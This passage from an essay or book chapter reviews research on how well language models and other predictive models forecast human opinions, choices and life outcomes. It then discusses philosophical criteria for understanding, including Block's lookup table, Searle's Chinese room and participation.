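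Other language models show similar differences. In *CogBattery* (2026), which compares 54 models with people, the models repeated lists of nine digits correctly 75% of the time, compared with 33% for people. People did better at repeating three digits backwards, getting 96% right compared with the models' 61%. The comparison is not really about memory, because the digits remain in the text the model is processing, as if a person could keep looking at the list.

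This matters for prediction because limits explain many human errors. Someone who forgets the ninth digit will probably also lose track of a long set of directions or a complicated story. A model without this memory limit can learn that people make mistakes in each situation, but it may need separate evidence for each. It would then be least reliable in new situations, where a theory of memory would help most.

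Another criticism is that Centaur may rely on patterns in a participant's past choices rather than on information about the experiment. Oh and Gobet cite earlier tests in which it kept most of its accuracy when researchers removed the instructions or left only the choices. Centaur's developers had not answered Live Science's questions about one of these studies when the site published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*

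The original paper contains a partial answer. Musslick (2025) points out that a model may predict each choice well from a person's earlier ones and still behave implausibly when it acts alone. To check for this, Binz and colleagues had Centaur play through three kinds of experiment using its own choices. In one that measures how people explore, it averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. In economic games where the task was to predict another player's moves, it predicted human players correctly 64% of the time but artificial players only 35%, and people in the original study had shown the same pattern. These results make it unlikely that Centaur merely repeats recent choices, though they don't address the 256 digits.

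Oh and Gobet tested the criticism more directly on their own smaller versions. They kept the participants' choices but replaced what the participants had seen and the feedback they had received with generic placeholders. This removed about three-quarters of what the models had gained from training and left them worse than chance, so the models had clearly been using the content of the experiments. Even so, Oh and Gobet say that such models explain nothing about how people reach a choice, and they recommend them mainly for estimating how predictable people are in a given experiment. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, a criticism that depends on whether prediction can amount to understanding.

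### Whose opinions get easier to predict

Larger models' predictions don't improve equally for every country. Ziems and colleagues combined each of the 35 open models' results on tests of knowledge, common sense, reasoning and programming into a score for general ability. Differences in this score explained 60% of the variation in how well the models predicted opinions in Canada, compared with 8% in Myanmar and 6% in Pakistan.

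The researchers suspected that the models had read too little about some countries, so they counted mentions of ten large cities in each of eight countries in a sample of one billion training tokens. Canada's cities came up 27,107 times and Myanmar's 761 times. A model's general ability tended to predict its accuracy better for countries whose cities came up more often, with a correlation of 0.7. City names are a crude measure of how much people have written about a country's values, and eight countries is a small sample, but the pattern is what one would expect if the training text lacks information the models need.

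In the controlled series, predictions for Myanmar improved very regularly with computation (r² = 0.9), but among the open models, greater general ability hardly helped. This is possibly because the controlled models all learned from the same kind of text, so a larger one could make better use of the little it contained about Myanmar. The open models come from different companies, and a company can raise its model's general score by adding mathematics, code and English textbooks, which contain nothing about what people in Myanmar think. If so, more computation would improve predictions for Myanmar, but the improvements developers usually aim for would not.

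### Matching disagreement

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on a broader set of 20 datasets, including moral dilemmas, financial gambles, personality questionnaires and opinion surveys from many countries. The models had to predict what share of a group would choose each answer. A score of 100 means a perfect match, and 0 means no better than assuming every answer is equally common.

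Suppose 90% of people say they would keep a promise to a neighbour and 10% say they wouldn't. An even split is 40 percentage points away from the truth. A model that predicts 70% and 30% is 20 points away, which is half the distance, so it scores 50. (The actual test averages the distance for an even split over each dataset.)

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most scored below 20, and ten had negative scores, so their predictions were further from the truth than an even split. Within a family of models, multiplying the number of parameters by a fixed factor added a roughly constant number of points. This agrees with the improvement Ziems and colleagues found, but means each further point requires adding more parameters than the one before.

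Letting models reason for longer made little difference. Claude's score fell slightly, to 39.5, when it could write up to 4,000 tokens before answering, while another model gained about one point. Hu and colleagues suggest that deliberate reasoning poorly matches the quick, often intuitive way people answer. They tested only a few models this way, all now old.

In a comparison of 13 base models with assistants made from them, assistant training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where most people agree. The gain shrank as disagreement increased, and on the most divisive questions the assistants did worse than the base models. The correlation between disagreement and gain was −0.94.

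The reason is probably that the two kinds of training reward different things. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the distribution of people's answers, while assistant training rewards it for giving a good answer, which makes that answer increasingly likely and the others less so. Hu and colleagues estimate that assistant training directly improved scores by 6.5 points, probably through better instruction-following, but lowered them by 1.7 points by narrowing the range of answers. They took the base models' predictions from token probabilities but asked the assistants to state percentages, so part of the contrast may come from the method.

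Ziems and colleagues used only base models because a model trained as an assistant may not show in its answers what it learned in pretraining about how people disagree.

The models had particular trouble with questionnaires about conspiracy theories and willingness to manipulate others, where even the best often did worse than an even split across the possible answers. Hu and colleagues think assistant training discourages models from expressing such views, even when predicting the answers of people who hold them. The models were also better at predicting stated opinions than choices in gambles or moral dilemmas.

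Naming a specific group usually made the predictions worse. Scores fell by an average of 9.9 points when groups were defined by how religious their members were, 5.0 when defined by political views, and only 1.2 when defined by gender. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ most, so the drop would probably be smaller on other questions.

Neither they nor Ziems and colleagues tested a model known to have a trillion parameters. Running both sets of tests on K2's base version would show whether the improvement continues at that size, at least for a mixture-of-experts model.

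### Whether progress in mathematics and code carries over

The most impressive recent results in AI are in mathematics and programming. If they came from a general ability that also applies to people, they would be a reason to expect rapid progress in predicting human affairs.

The evidence for such a link is weak. Among the open models that Ziems and colleagues tested, these were the correlations between test scores and success at predicting people (all the signs are changed so that a positive number means better models predict better):

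| Test | Opinions in Canada | Later answers in the American study |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense (Winograd) | 0.78 | not given |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Reasoning in several steps (MuSR) | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.38 | 0.10 |

In SimBench, models' scores correlated at 0.94 with their scores on a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, but only at 0.48 with their scores in competition mathematics. Hu and colleagues calculated these figures from just eight models, so the correlation of 0.48 could easily be due to chance.

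Correlations like these can't show what mathematical training does to a model, since the models also differ in many other ways. Ziems and colleagues also left out models trained with the reinforcement learning that produced much of the recent progress. To measure the effect of mathematical training, researchers would need to test the same model on the same human data before and after it learned to solve harder mathematical problems.

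In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a broader reason for caution in the "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but don't think success on verifiable tasks is a good measure of what it can do elsewhere.

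The research organisation METR found a similar difference in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Models were still improving exponentially on tasks whose results a computer can check. But when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its researchers judged none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

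Predicting people falls partly on each side of this divide. No program can grade Maria's apology, but anyone can check whether she turned up on Friday. One such outcome is weak evidence of whether a predicted probability was right, but with thousands of them a developer can measure a model's accuracy precisely and train it to predict better.

Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, show how much difference this can make. The news site Upworthy had tested different headlines for the same article on randomly chosen readers between 2013 and 2015. Jung and An took 2,892 pairs of headlines in which one had attracted clearly more clicks, and asked models to pick the winner:

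| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, asked directly | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked directly | 72.1% |
| The same Qwen3 model, trained on earlier clicks | 86.5% |

Anthropic hasn't published the size of Opus 5.5, but it is one of the strongest current models, and it predicted far better than the small model when neither had been trained on the clicks. Training on the clicks still mattered more than which of the two models was used. Even a model with 0.6 billion parameters, once trained on the clicks, beat every leading model that Jung and An prompted without training.

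The small model's mistakes suggest why. When asked directly, it tended to choose headlines that contained a question, but those got fewer clicks. People often say they like one thing and click on another, and ordinary text contains far more of what they say than of what they click on. A company with billions of recorded clicks can correct for this, but there is no comparable record of how neighbours treat one another. Records also don't help much when the text leaves out what matters. In a test with short videos, Jung and An found that no method using text alone predicted how long people would watch much better than chance.

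## How predictable a single life is

In the tests by Ziems and colleagues, predictions of what people would say years later improved most slowly as models grew. Perhaps earlier facts about a person only partly determine what happens to them, which would limit how accurate a model of any size could be. Social scientists have tried to find that limit, partly by holding contests.

### Six outcomes and 160 teams

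The best known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It drew on a study that had followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. Contestants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age nine. The data came from interviews with parents, teachers and the children, and from tests and home visits.

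The task was to predict six things about the family when the child was 15: the child's school grades and grit (perseverance), the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. The organisers released the answers for half the families and kept the rest for scoring.

They scored entries by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average for every family. *The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) reports that the 160 teams' best scores were 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.19 means the typical error is only 10% smaller than if the model had guessed the average every time.

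A regression on four variables beat many of the entries and was only slightly worse than the winning ones. Three of the variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth. The fourth was the same outcome, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine.

The teams used very different methods, but even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. The teams also tended to fail on the same families. This suggests that the methods mattered less than the information missing from the data, although about 2,000 families is a small number to learn from.

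### What the models missed

To find out what had gone wrong, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades had been far from the best entry's prediction. Grades ran from 1 to 4:

| Child | Predicted | Actual | What the interviews revealed |
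|---|---|---|---|
| Bella | 3.06 | 1.50 | Her father died after the period the data covered, and her mother became depressed |
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He moved his online schooling to the basement, where he played video games |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour got her ready for school, and her grandparents' address got her into a better one |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | Her relationship with her mother was far worse than the survey's lowest answer, "not very close" |

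People can nearly always find a reason for something once they know it happened, so these stories don't prove what caused the grades. The researchers tried to limit this problem by making sure the main interviewer in each case didn't know the child's predicted or actual grades.

Lundberg and colleagues divide prediction error into two parts. Suppose that X is everything recorded about a person, Y is what happens to them, and f(X) is the model's prediction. Then, on average,

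squared error = variance of Y among people with the same X + (f(X) − mean of Y among people with the same X)²

They call the first part irreducible error and the second learning error. For example, two children with identical records might get grades of 3.5 and 1.5. A model has to predict the same grade for both, and the best choice is 2.5, which leaves an average squared error of 1. A model that predicts 2.8 has an error of 1.09, of which better training could remove only 0.09. A language model's loss splits in the same way into an irreducible and a reducible part.

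More families in the training data would lower the learning error but leave the irreducible error unchanged. More facts about each family would lower the irreducible error, but they can raise the learning error because the model has more combinations of facts to learn. Even if all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no questions, they would allow 2^12,942 different records, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

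"Irreducible" here means irreducible with the records in question. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) objects to calling an outcome unpredictable without specifying the data used, since an outcome that is hard to predict from one set of facts may be easy to predict from another. The interviews don't record how Bella's father died, but if he had been ill for years, his medical records might have given some warning of her trouble at school. So the Challenge measured the limit of prediction from one survey, and a different kind of record could allow better predictions.

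### Danish lives as sentences

*Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2024) used much richer records from Denmark's registers, which list people's jobs, incomes, addresses and hospital visits by date. The researchers turned each entry into a short sentence in an artificial language. For example, a sentence might record that a castle guard in Elsinore earned 20,000 kroner in September 2012. A person's sentences from 2008 to 2015 made up a text.

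Their model, life2vec, has 8.4 million parameters. It first learned to fill in missing words in these texts and to detect events in the wrong order. It was not given the meanings of the 100 words for income levels, but it arranged them in order from lowest to highest. The researchers then trained it to predict who, among people aged 35 to 65, would die within four years.

The supplement to *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* compares it with simpler methods. The correlation score is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of deaths and the share of survivals that a method gets right, so predicting that everyone will survive earns 50%:

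| Method | Correlation score | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| life2vec | 0.41 | 78.8% |
| Recurrent network (an older design) | 0.37 | 77.8% |
| Logistic regression | 0.15 | 63.9% |
| Age and sex only | 0.06 | 55.5% |

The older network did almost as well from the same records. Details in the records mattered about as much as the choice of network. Without information on people's industry, occupation and employment status, life2vec's correlation score fell from 0.41 to 0.38. The researchers looked at five people who had died although life2vec had rated them among the safest. Two had been in accidents, two had cancer and one had a heart attack.

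Savcisens and colleagues present their results as evidence that detailed data make accurate individual predictions possible, despite the limits the Challenge seemed to show. But death may be easier to predict than eviction, because hospital records often show the illness that precedes a death, while the registers may contain no sign that someone is about to be evicted. In predicting people's answers to ten questions about how outgoing they were, life2vec did significantly better than the older network on only four.

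The sample is also limited to eight years in one country, and it excludes people with little or no registered income because the researchers required at least 12 income records in 2015. People who avoid doctors have few health records, regardless of their health.

### Larger records

Health records offer the best evidence that scale helps. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Comet, a family of models trained on the records of 118 million patients. The largest has 1 billion parameters. As the models grew, their loss fell along a power law and their accuracy improved on nearly all the medical tasks. On most tasks, accuracy had not levelled off. Given one patient who returned to hospital within 30 days and one who didn't, the largest model gave the first a higher risk 77% of the time, compared with 72% for the best model built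 only for that task.

Comet could predict some illnesses much earlier than others. It was hardly better than chance at predicting acute pancreatitis, a sudden inflammation, until the day of the diagnosis. But it often flagged cancers and alcoholic liver disease, which develop slowly, well before diagnosis.

These models are tiny compared with other language models because there are fewer medical records than text to train on. Waxler and colleagues found that training used computation most efficiently at about 1,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for ordinary text. If that ratio held, a trillion-parameter model would need 10^15 tokens. Even if it reused each record as often as the largest Comet model did, it would need records from about 70 billion patients, more than eight times the number of people alive.

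A model that has already learned from text might need fewer records. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, took a language model with 24 billion parameters and trained it further on the life histories of about 65,000 Germans, written out in words. It then had to predict the next event in a life, such as a marriage, a new job or a diagnosis:

| Method | Right event | Right event and age |
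|---|---|---|
| LifeSentence | 61.6% | 35.3% |
| Decision trees | 58.2% | 15.0% |
| Logistic regression | 52.9% | 8.6% |
| Transformer (the usual design for language models), trained only on the life histories | 50.4% | 8.8% |

The large lead in the last column suggests that the model had learned the usual timing of life events from ordinary text. It was much less impressive at predicting which event came next, beating decision trees by 3.4 percentage points. Some of these events are also easy to predict. The start of military service, for example, is almost always followed by its end.

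### A contest to predict births

The most thorough recent test of individual prediction used Dutch data. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict which people aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. One part of the contest used a survey and the other used national registers.

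The score, F1, combines two shares: how many of the people predicted to have a child did so, and how many of the people who had a child were predicted to. A perfect model scores 1.

| | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| People with known outcomes to learn from | 987 | About 4 million |
| Best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| One question about plans for children | 0.64 | Not available |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.88 to 0.96 |

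Births were more common in the survey sample, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. But when the researchers compared the two best models on the same people, the survey model still had the smaller error, although it learned from about 4,000 times fewer cases. The registers don't record whether people want a child, and Sivak and colleagues found that other survey answers couldn't make up for leaving that question out.

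A language model and a version of life2vec both scored 0.57 on the registers, slightly below the winning set of decision trees. Training on more than about 100,000 people improved results very little. The top five register models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child.

Sivak and colleagues estimated the ceiling by simulating a population. In the simulation, couples who wanted a child began trying at once, and chance determined when they conceived, whether the pregnancy ended in a birth, and whose contraception failed. Even a model given everyone's age, partnership and intentions couldn't score 1. The range in the table reflects uncertainty about how many births result from failed contraception.

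This ceiling could be too high, because real couples change their minds, separate or lose their jobs, or too low, because genes or health may explain some of what the simulation treats as luck. The best real models scored well below it, so there is probably room for improvement, but the contest gives little reason to expect larger training sets of the same kind to help.

### Three ways for a forecast to fail

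A forecast can fail because nobody recorded a relevant circumstance, such as Lola's helpful neighbour. It can also fail because of a chance event afterwards, which was one of MacIntyre's reasons for thinking human affairs unpredictable. Finally, a difference too small to measure can grow into a large one. For example, Maria might miss a bus by two seconds and meet her future husband while waiting for the next one. No realistic record of her life up to that morning would be precise enough to predict the marriage.

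If small differences double every month, making a record 1,000 times as precise extends a forecast by only about ten months, since 2^10 is 1,024. But small differences can also fade. Charles's grades fell when he moved to the basement, then recovered after his mother noticed and brought him back upstairs. None of these studies measured how often small differences in people's lives grow or fade, so this is the least certain of the three causes.

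| Cause of failure | More parameters or training tokens | Richer records of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded circumstances | Help only if the existing records contain clues the model has missed | Help directly |
| Chance events | Can improve the estimated odds, but can't reveal the outcome | Help if the event had warning signs |
| Sensitivity to small differences | Can't supply the missing precision | Extend the forecast a little |

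Trillions of tokens of training text can teach a language model how a father's death tends to affect a child's schooling, but the model can't apply this to a particular child unless someone tells it that her father has died. Making the forecast later also helps, because some of the chance events will already have happened.

### Knowing the climate but not the weather

Meteorologists understand the physics of the atmosphere well. They can't say whether it will rain in a particular town on a particular day next July, but they can confidently predict whether July there will be warmer than January. The same physics governs both, but daily weather depends on small disturbances that mostly average out over a season.

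Delphi-2M, a model of human disease, gives similarly uneven results. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) trained it on the health records of about 400,000 people in Britain, then used it to simulate one possible future for each of more than 63,000 others, starting at age 60. Across the whole group, the simulated rates of disease at ages 70 to 75 closely matched the real ones. For individuals, only 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct in the first year, and less than 14% were correct 20 years later. Predictions based on age and sex alone were correct 12% to 13% of the time.

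This test is harsh because even a model with exactly the right probabilities would do badly on it. If everyone in a group has a 10% chance of a disease, a simulation that gives it to a random tenth of them will mostly pick the wrong people.

Low scores in the Fragile Families Challenge are also compatible with real rules. Suppose half of all people have a 95% chance of keeping a promise, the other half have an 85% chance, and nothing else about them helps predict whether they will keep it. A model that places every person in the correct half would predict as well as possible, but its R² would be only 0.03 because nearly all the variation is chance. The lowest winning score in the Challenge was about the same.

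The calculation doesn't show that such rules exist. Accurate predictions for a group don't show it either, since an insurer can use a table of past deaths to predict how many customers will die next year without knowing why anyone dies. A better test is whether a model can predict what happens when conditions change. A climate model based on physics can estimate what would happen if the sun became dimmer, while a table of past temperatures can't. Popper thought social scientists could also predict what would happen under stated conditions. Researchers could ask a language model how a new childcare subsidy would change the birth rate, then compare its answer with what happened in a country that introduced one after the model's training data ended.

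## What would count as understanding

Suppose a language model passed the childcare subsidy test by correctly predicting how the birth rate changed. According to the argument's fifth premise, a model that had learned the rules behind such changes would understand them. Whether that is true depends on what understanding requires, and people who disagree about language models often have different requirements in mind. Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues' *Philosophers On GPT-3* collects comments that nine philosophers made soon after the model's release. One, Amanda Askell, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that without a more precise account of understanding, it was difficult to say whether GPT-3 understood language. Another, David Chalmers, suspected that such models would force us to split the concept of understanding into several.

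### Five criteria

People have proposed at least five requirements. The case of Maria, who promised to drive Tom to the hospital and didn't come, shows how they differ:

- Prediction. The system gives accurate probabilities for what people will do or write, such as whether Maria will turn up.
- Explanation. It correctly answers "why" and "what if" questions, such as whether Maria would have come if Tom had reminded her on Thursday.
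- Consistency. It gives the same answer when someone rewords the question, and it gets new cases of the same kind right, such as a promise to feed a cat.
- Mechanism. Something inside the system matches the structure of the subject, and the system uses it. An internal state that stood for Maria's obligation would change when Tom released her from it, and altering that state would alter what the system said she owed him.
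- Participation. The system takes part in the life that the words describe. Its words refer to things in the world, and outcomes matter to it. Maria meets this criterion because she can make a promise and can lose a friend by breaking it.

Predicting text is equivalent to compressing it. A program can use a model's probabilities to store a text in about as many bits as the model's total loss on it, so a lower loss means a smaller file. On recent web pages, the base version of Kimi K2 had a loss of 0.491 bits per byte. A byte is 8 bits, so a program with access to the model could shrink such pages to about 6% of their original size.

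Gwern and Sutskever come close to equating understanding with prediction, and there is a good case for doing so. A model that predicts a text well enough to compress it heavily must have found many regularities in it. We also can't observe another person's understanding directly, so a teacher who wants to know whether a pupil understands fractions sets a problem and looks at the answer.

A prediction can be right without capturing what causes the outcome. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but holding the needle up won't prevent the storm. Someone who knew only that falling readings and storms go together would forecast well but be wrong about the effect of holding the needle.

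Many philosophers of science therefore require explanation as well. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) surveys the main proposals. Some philosophers hold that understanding something means identifying its causes, and others that it means explaining many facts with a few principles. On several accounts, a person who understands a subject can also handle new situations and say what would have happened if things had been different.

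Prediction comes closer to explanation when a model has to predict a wider range of things. A model of all kinds of writing has to predict passages in which somebody tampers with a barometer, and it can't do that well unless it has learned that changing the reading doesn't stop the storm. But writing covers only the changes that people have made or imagined, so the model could still be wrong about others.

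### A table of conversations

The philosopher Ned Block made a well-known case for looking inside the system in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). In his thought experiment, programmers list every sensible conversation up to a certain length. A judge types a sentence, and the machine finds all the listed conversations that start with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that start with those three sentences, and so on.

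Up to its length limit, this machine would converse as sensibly as a person. If the programmers were careful, it would also explain why Maria didn't come and give the same verdict however the judge put the question. If they stored how often people give each reply, it could predict conversations too. But it only looks things up, and Block concluded that it has no intelligence of its own. He argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. His argument counts against Alan Turing's proposal to judge machines by typed conversation. A text for the online course *24.09x Minds and Machines* presents that proposal as an especially influential behaviourist definition of intelligence.

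A language model can't be a complete table of this kind. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible sequences of 100 tokens, or about 75 words, is

50,000^100 = 5^100 × 10^400 ≈ 10^470.

A model with a trillion parameters could store at most 10^12 of these, even at one parameter each, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

Nearly all of those sequences are gibberish, which Block's programmers would leave out. We can roughly estimate how many remain from Hoffmann's estimate of the irreducible loss, 1.69 nats per token. That is equivalent to choosing among about 5.4 equally likely tokens at each step, which gives 5.4^100, or about 10^73, sequences of 100 tokens. There are still about 10^61 sequences for each parameter, so a model that responds sensibly to most of them must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

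The sum doesn't show that the model has learned rules. The model could combine a much smaller store of memorised passages with shortcuts, just as the network trained on taxi rides worked despite its faulty map.

Some philosophers think Block drew the wrong lesson. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to his paper, argues that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its processes. One could support this by pointing out that the machine can't report what happened this morning if its list was finished last year, and can't reply once the conversation passes its length limit. If so, a judge could expose the machine by asking enough questions, without looking inside it. But the judge would have to know where the limits were, and might never reach them.

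Even someone who cares only about a language model's behaviour has a reason to ask about mechanism, because mechanism determines what the model will do in cases that nobody has tested. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, imagine two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by finding shared values and the other by making threats. Anybody choosing one of them for the next negotiation would want to know how each got the discount.

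### The man in the room

John Searle's 1980 Chinese room thought experiment challenges even people who accept Block's argument. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He matches the characters by shape and passes out the characters the rules specify, which readers of Chinese take for good answers. He understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle argued that a computer running a program has nothing that the man lacks, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

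The rules in Searle's Chinese room can be arbitrarily complex, whereas Block's machine only searches a list. They could include every step a language model carries out. If Searle is right, a model could therefore predict, explain and answer consistently, using an internal mechanism with exactly the right structure, and still not understand.

The most common response, which Searle called the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of the system and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply argue that the man may be carrying out a process that understands Chinese without understanding it himself, just as no single brain cell understands what a person says.

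According to the robot reply, the room lacks understanding because nothing connects its symbols to the world, and cameras and mechanical arms would provide that connection. Searle objected that the camera's signals would reach the man as more symbols. In another reply, the rules simulate every brain cell of a Chinese speaker. In response, Searle imagined the man opening and closing valves in a vast network of water pipes arranged like those cells, and thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. His critics answer that this isn't obvious, since brain cells look no more likely to produce understanding than pipes do.

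Searle's argument relies heavily on the reader's intuition about the scene, and an accurate scene would be much stranger. Each active parameter takes part in about two arithmetic operations per token, so Kimi K2 needs about 65 billion operations to produce one token. At one operation a second, without sleep, the man would need roughly 2,000 years for each token. Nobody has reliable intuitions about a system like that. This weakens Searle's case, but it doesn't show that the system understands.

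### An oracle that gives no reasons

The room gives fluent explanations, possibly without understanding them. An oracle would present the opposite problem if it predicted every human act without error but couldn't give a reason for any of them. If Tom asked whether Maria would come on Friday, it could answer no but couldn't tell him why. Centaur, the model that predicted people's choices in psychology experiments without a theory of how they choose, is a small step toward such an oracle.

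The physicist David Deutsch argued in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) that prediction is not the same as understanding. He imagined an oracle that could predict the result of any experiment, and argued that it would not replace theories. Given the design of a spaceship, it could predict an explosion on launch, but engineers would have to work out for themselves what was wrong with the design. If understanding were just prediction, such an oracle would understand people better than anyone ever has.

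What Tom can learn from the oracle depends on what he can ask. If it foresees only what will actually happen, he learns that Maria won't come but not what he could do about it. If it also accepts conditions, he can ask whether she would come if he phoned her on Thursday. If the answer changes to yes, he has good reason to suspect that she would otherwise have forgotten. Tom has then worked out the "why" himself from the oracle's answers to "what if" questions.

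Researchers could do this on a large scale. Twenty yes-or-no circumstances, such as whether Maria has a car and whether it is raining, have 1,048,576 combinations. Researchers could get the oracle's verdict on each combination, then look for a short rule that fits all the verdicts.

Failure to state reasons is also weak evidence against understanding, because people can't explain much of what they know how to do, such as apologize well. Those who require explanation can reply that such skills aren't what scientists mean by understanding, but then much of what people know about living together isn't understanding either.

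An ordinary person makes a useful comparison. The table assumes that the three imaginary systems work as described and that the room's rule book is a good predictor:

| Criterion | Block's table | Chinese room | Oracle | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Yes, up to its limit | Yes | Yes | Often wrong |
| Explanation | Yes, from stored answers | Yes, in Chinese | "What if" at most | Usually |
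| Consistency | Yes, up to its limit | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Mechanism | No | Depends on the rules | Unknown | Presumably |
| Participation | No | No | No | Yes |

Tom is the worst predictor of the four, but he is the only one whose understanding of promises nobody doubts. The word "presumably" marks a guess, because nobody has located his grasp of promising in his brain. Either people don't normally look for great predictive power when they say that someone understands, or they are generous when they judge other people.

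### Having something at stake

Participation is the only criterion in the table that Tom meets and the other three fail. The philosopher John Haugeland made the case for it, writing that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". In a 1979 paper, he argued that readers can follow a story partly because they have lives that can go well or badly. They see why it matters that Maria didn't come, because people have let them down too.

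Followers of Wittgenstein reach a similar view through his account of language. He held that words get their meaning from the activities in which people use them, such as giving orders, thanking someone or telling a joke. "I promise" means something because other people will hold the speaker to it. A system that nobody can hold to anything can't make a promise, however well it words one. Carlos Montemayor, a contributor to Zimmermann and colleagues' collection, adds that language serves needs, and that only beings with needs care whether something satisfies them. He also thinks that genuine communication depends on people trusting each other and attending to the same things.

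In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi applies the idea to medicine. He imagines a patient who discovers that a doctor has never encountered a body and has only read millions of patient reports. The doctor's explanations would sound the same as before, but the patient would no longer trust them.

This example combines two complaints. The patient may fear that such a doctor will make more mistakes, which a comparison of diagnoses could test. Or the patient may feel that something would be missing even if the doctor were never wrong. Only the second complaint supports treating participation as a separate criterion.

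Quattrociocchi also asked 50 people and six language models to rate the credibility of news sources. The ratings were often similar, but people justified theirs by referring to facts, earlier events and experience, while the models' justifications reflected patterns in language. He concludes that a model "cannot represent truth in the first place", which goes well beyond the evidence. A written justification is a poor guide to what a network computed, and Othello-GPT kept an internal record of a board it had never seen.

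Reference is a separate issue from having a stake. Bender and Koller argued that their octopus didn't know what the word "coconut" meant because it couldn't pick one out. However, the philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and his word "elm" still referred to elms because he belonged to a community in which some people could tell them apart. A model's words might refer in the same way, through the people who wrote its training text. The two sides disagree about whether a text predictor belongs to that community or only copies its words.

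Participation isn't enough for understanding. A baby takes part in family life and has a great deal at stake, but it doesn't understand promises. It is less clear whether understanding is possible without participation. A historian can understand debt in ancient Rome without having taken part in it, but has probably owed money at some point.

Companies now give models tools, so a model can book the taxi that takes Tom to the hospital. Its words then have consequences, but that doesn't make the outcome matter to the model. More parameters and text wouldn't obviously help either, since both only improve prediction.

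### Sixteen right answers in a row

Consistency is much easier to test. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) consists of 136 families of four questions that most people find easy. The questions in a family have the same logic but differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them.

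The researchers had 18 models answer each question six times. From the results they calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 right answers. The table gives the five best models, which averaged 86% on this measure, and Claude Opus 5.5, which came twelfth:

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
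| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Some drop is inevitable, because one mistake fails the whole family. If the top five had made mistakes at random, at their average rate of about 3%, they would have got all 16 right only 60% of the time. Their mistakes were instead concentrated on particular questions.

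These failures rarely meant that a model lacked the ability a family tested. When one of the 12 best models failed anything in a family, it usually failed only one question and got the other three right on all six tries. Different models also tended to fail the same question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and they made few mistakes on the other three. A change that didn't affect the logic was enough to make them fail, which is what the consistency criterion should detect.

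Only some of this is relevant to human life. Misreading pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. On text-only families, the nine best models got all 16 right between 83% and 97% of the time. Only two of the 136 families covered causes and "what if" questions, so the exam gives almost no evidence about explanation.

In 8% of the wrong answers, the model made a more revealing mistake. It accepted a false premise, or it solved the familiar version of a puzzle and ignored a detail that the researchers had changed. The imagined society whose promises lapse at sunset would test for the same mistake.

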